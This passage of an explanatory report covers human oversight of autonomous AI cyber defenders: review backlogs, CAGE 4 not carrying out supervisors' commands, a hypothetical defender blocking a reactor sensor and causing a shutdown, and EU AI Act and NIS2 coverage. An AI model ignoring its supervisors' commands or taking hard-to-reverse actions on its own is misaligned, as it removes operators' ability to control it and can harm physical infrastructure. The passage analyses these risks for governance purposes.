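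Approval also becomes less meaningful as requests pile up. If a defender makes 300 requests a day and each needs five minutes of review, staff need 25 hours, more than three people can manage in eight-hour shifts. They may start approving requests without checking them. MalwareTech says backlogs of false and low-quality alerts already give attackers enough time to succeed. Staff also need confirmation that an approved action happened, and CAGE 4 didn't provide it when it didn't carry out supervisors' commands.

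### When a block can stop a physical process

In factories, power stations and waterworks, computers control physical equipment, so an action that is easy to reverse on the network may have physical effects that are hard to undo. Suppose a chemical reactor shuts down if its controller receives no temperature reading for ten seconds. A defender misclassifies the sensor as an intruder and blocks it. An engineer removes the block a minute later, but restarting the reactor takes two days. Setting the block to expire after 30 minutes would not have prevented the shutdown. Without the automatic shutdown, the controller might keep heating the reactor based on an old reading, which could be dangerous.

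In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NCSC and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and responsible for safety, and to make sure that an AI failure doesn't disrupt critical operations. They also warn against relying on large language models for safety decisions.

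This advice covers AI in industrial systems generally, not just security tools. But in the reactor example, blocking the sensor is a safety decision even if the defender's designers see it only as a security measure. The agencies also suggest sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A defender set up this way could warn operators but couldn't block anything itself.

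### How the EU AI Act treats defensive software

Laws on AI may not cover the harm learned defenders can do well. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that current rules assume people remain central to decisions, which machine-speed defence no longer guarantees. The paper examines the problem through energy systems and smart grids.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A defender that only responds to intrusions on a power company's network would therefore probably fall outside this category, even if a mistaken block could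 cut off the electricity.

A recital helps courts interpret the Act but isn't a binding rule. Because the exclusion uses the word "solely", a product that both detects intrusions and controls equipment might not qualify. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of essential services, also requires operators to manage security risks and plan for business continuity. An operator would therefore still have reason to limit what its defender may do alone, even where the AI Act doesn't require human oversight.
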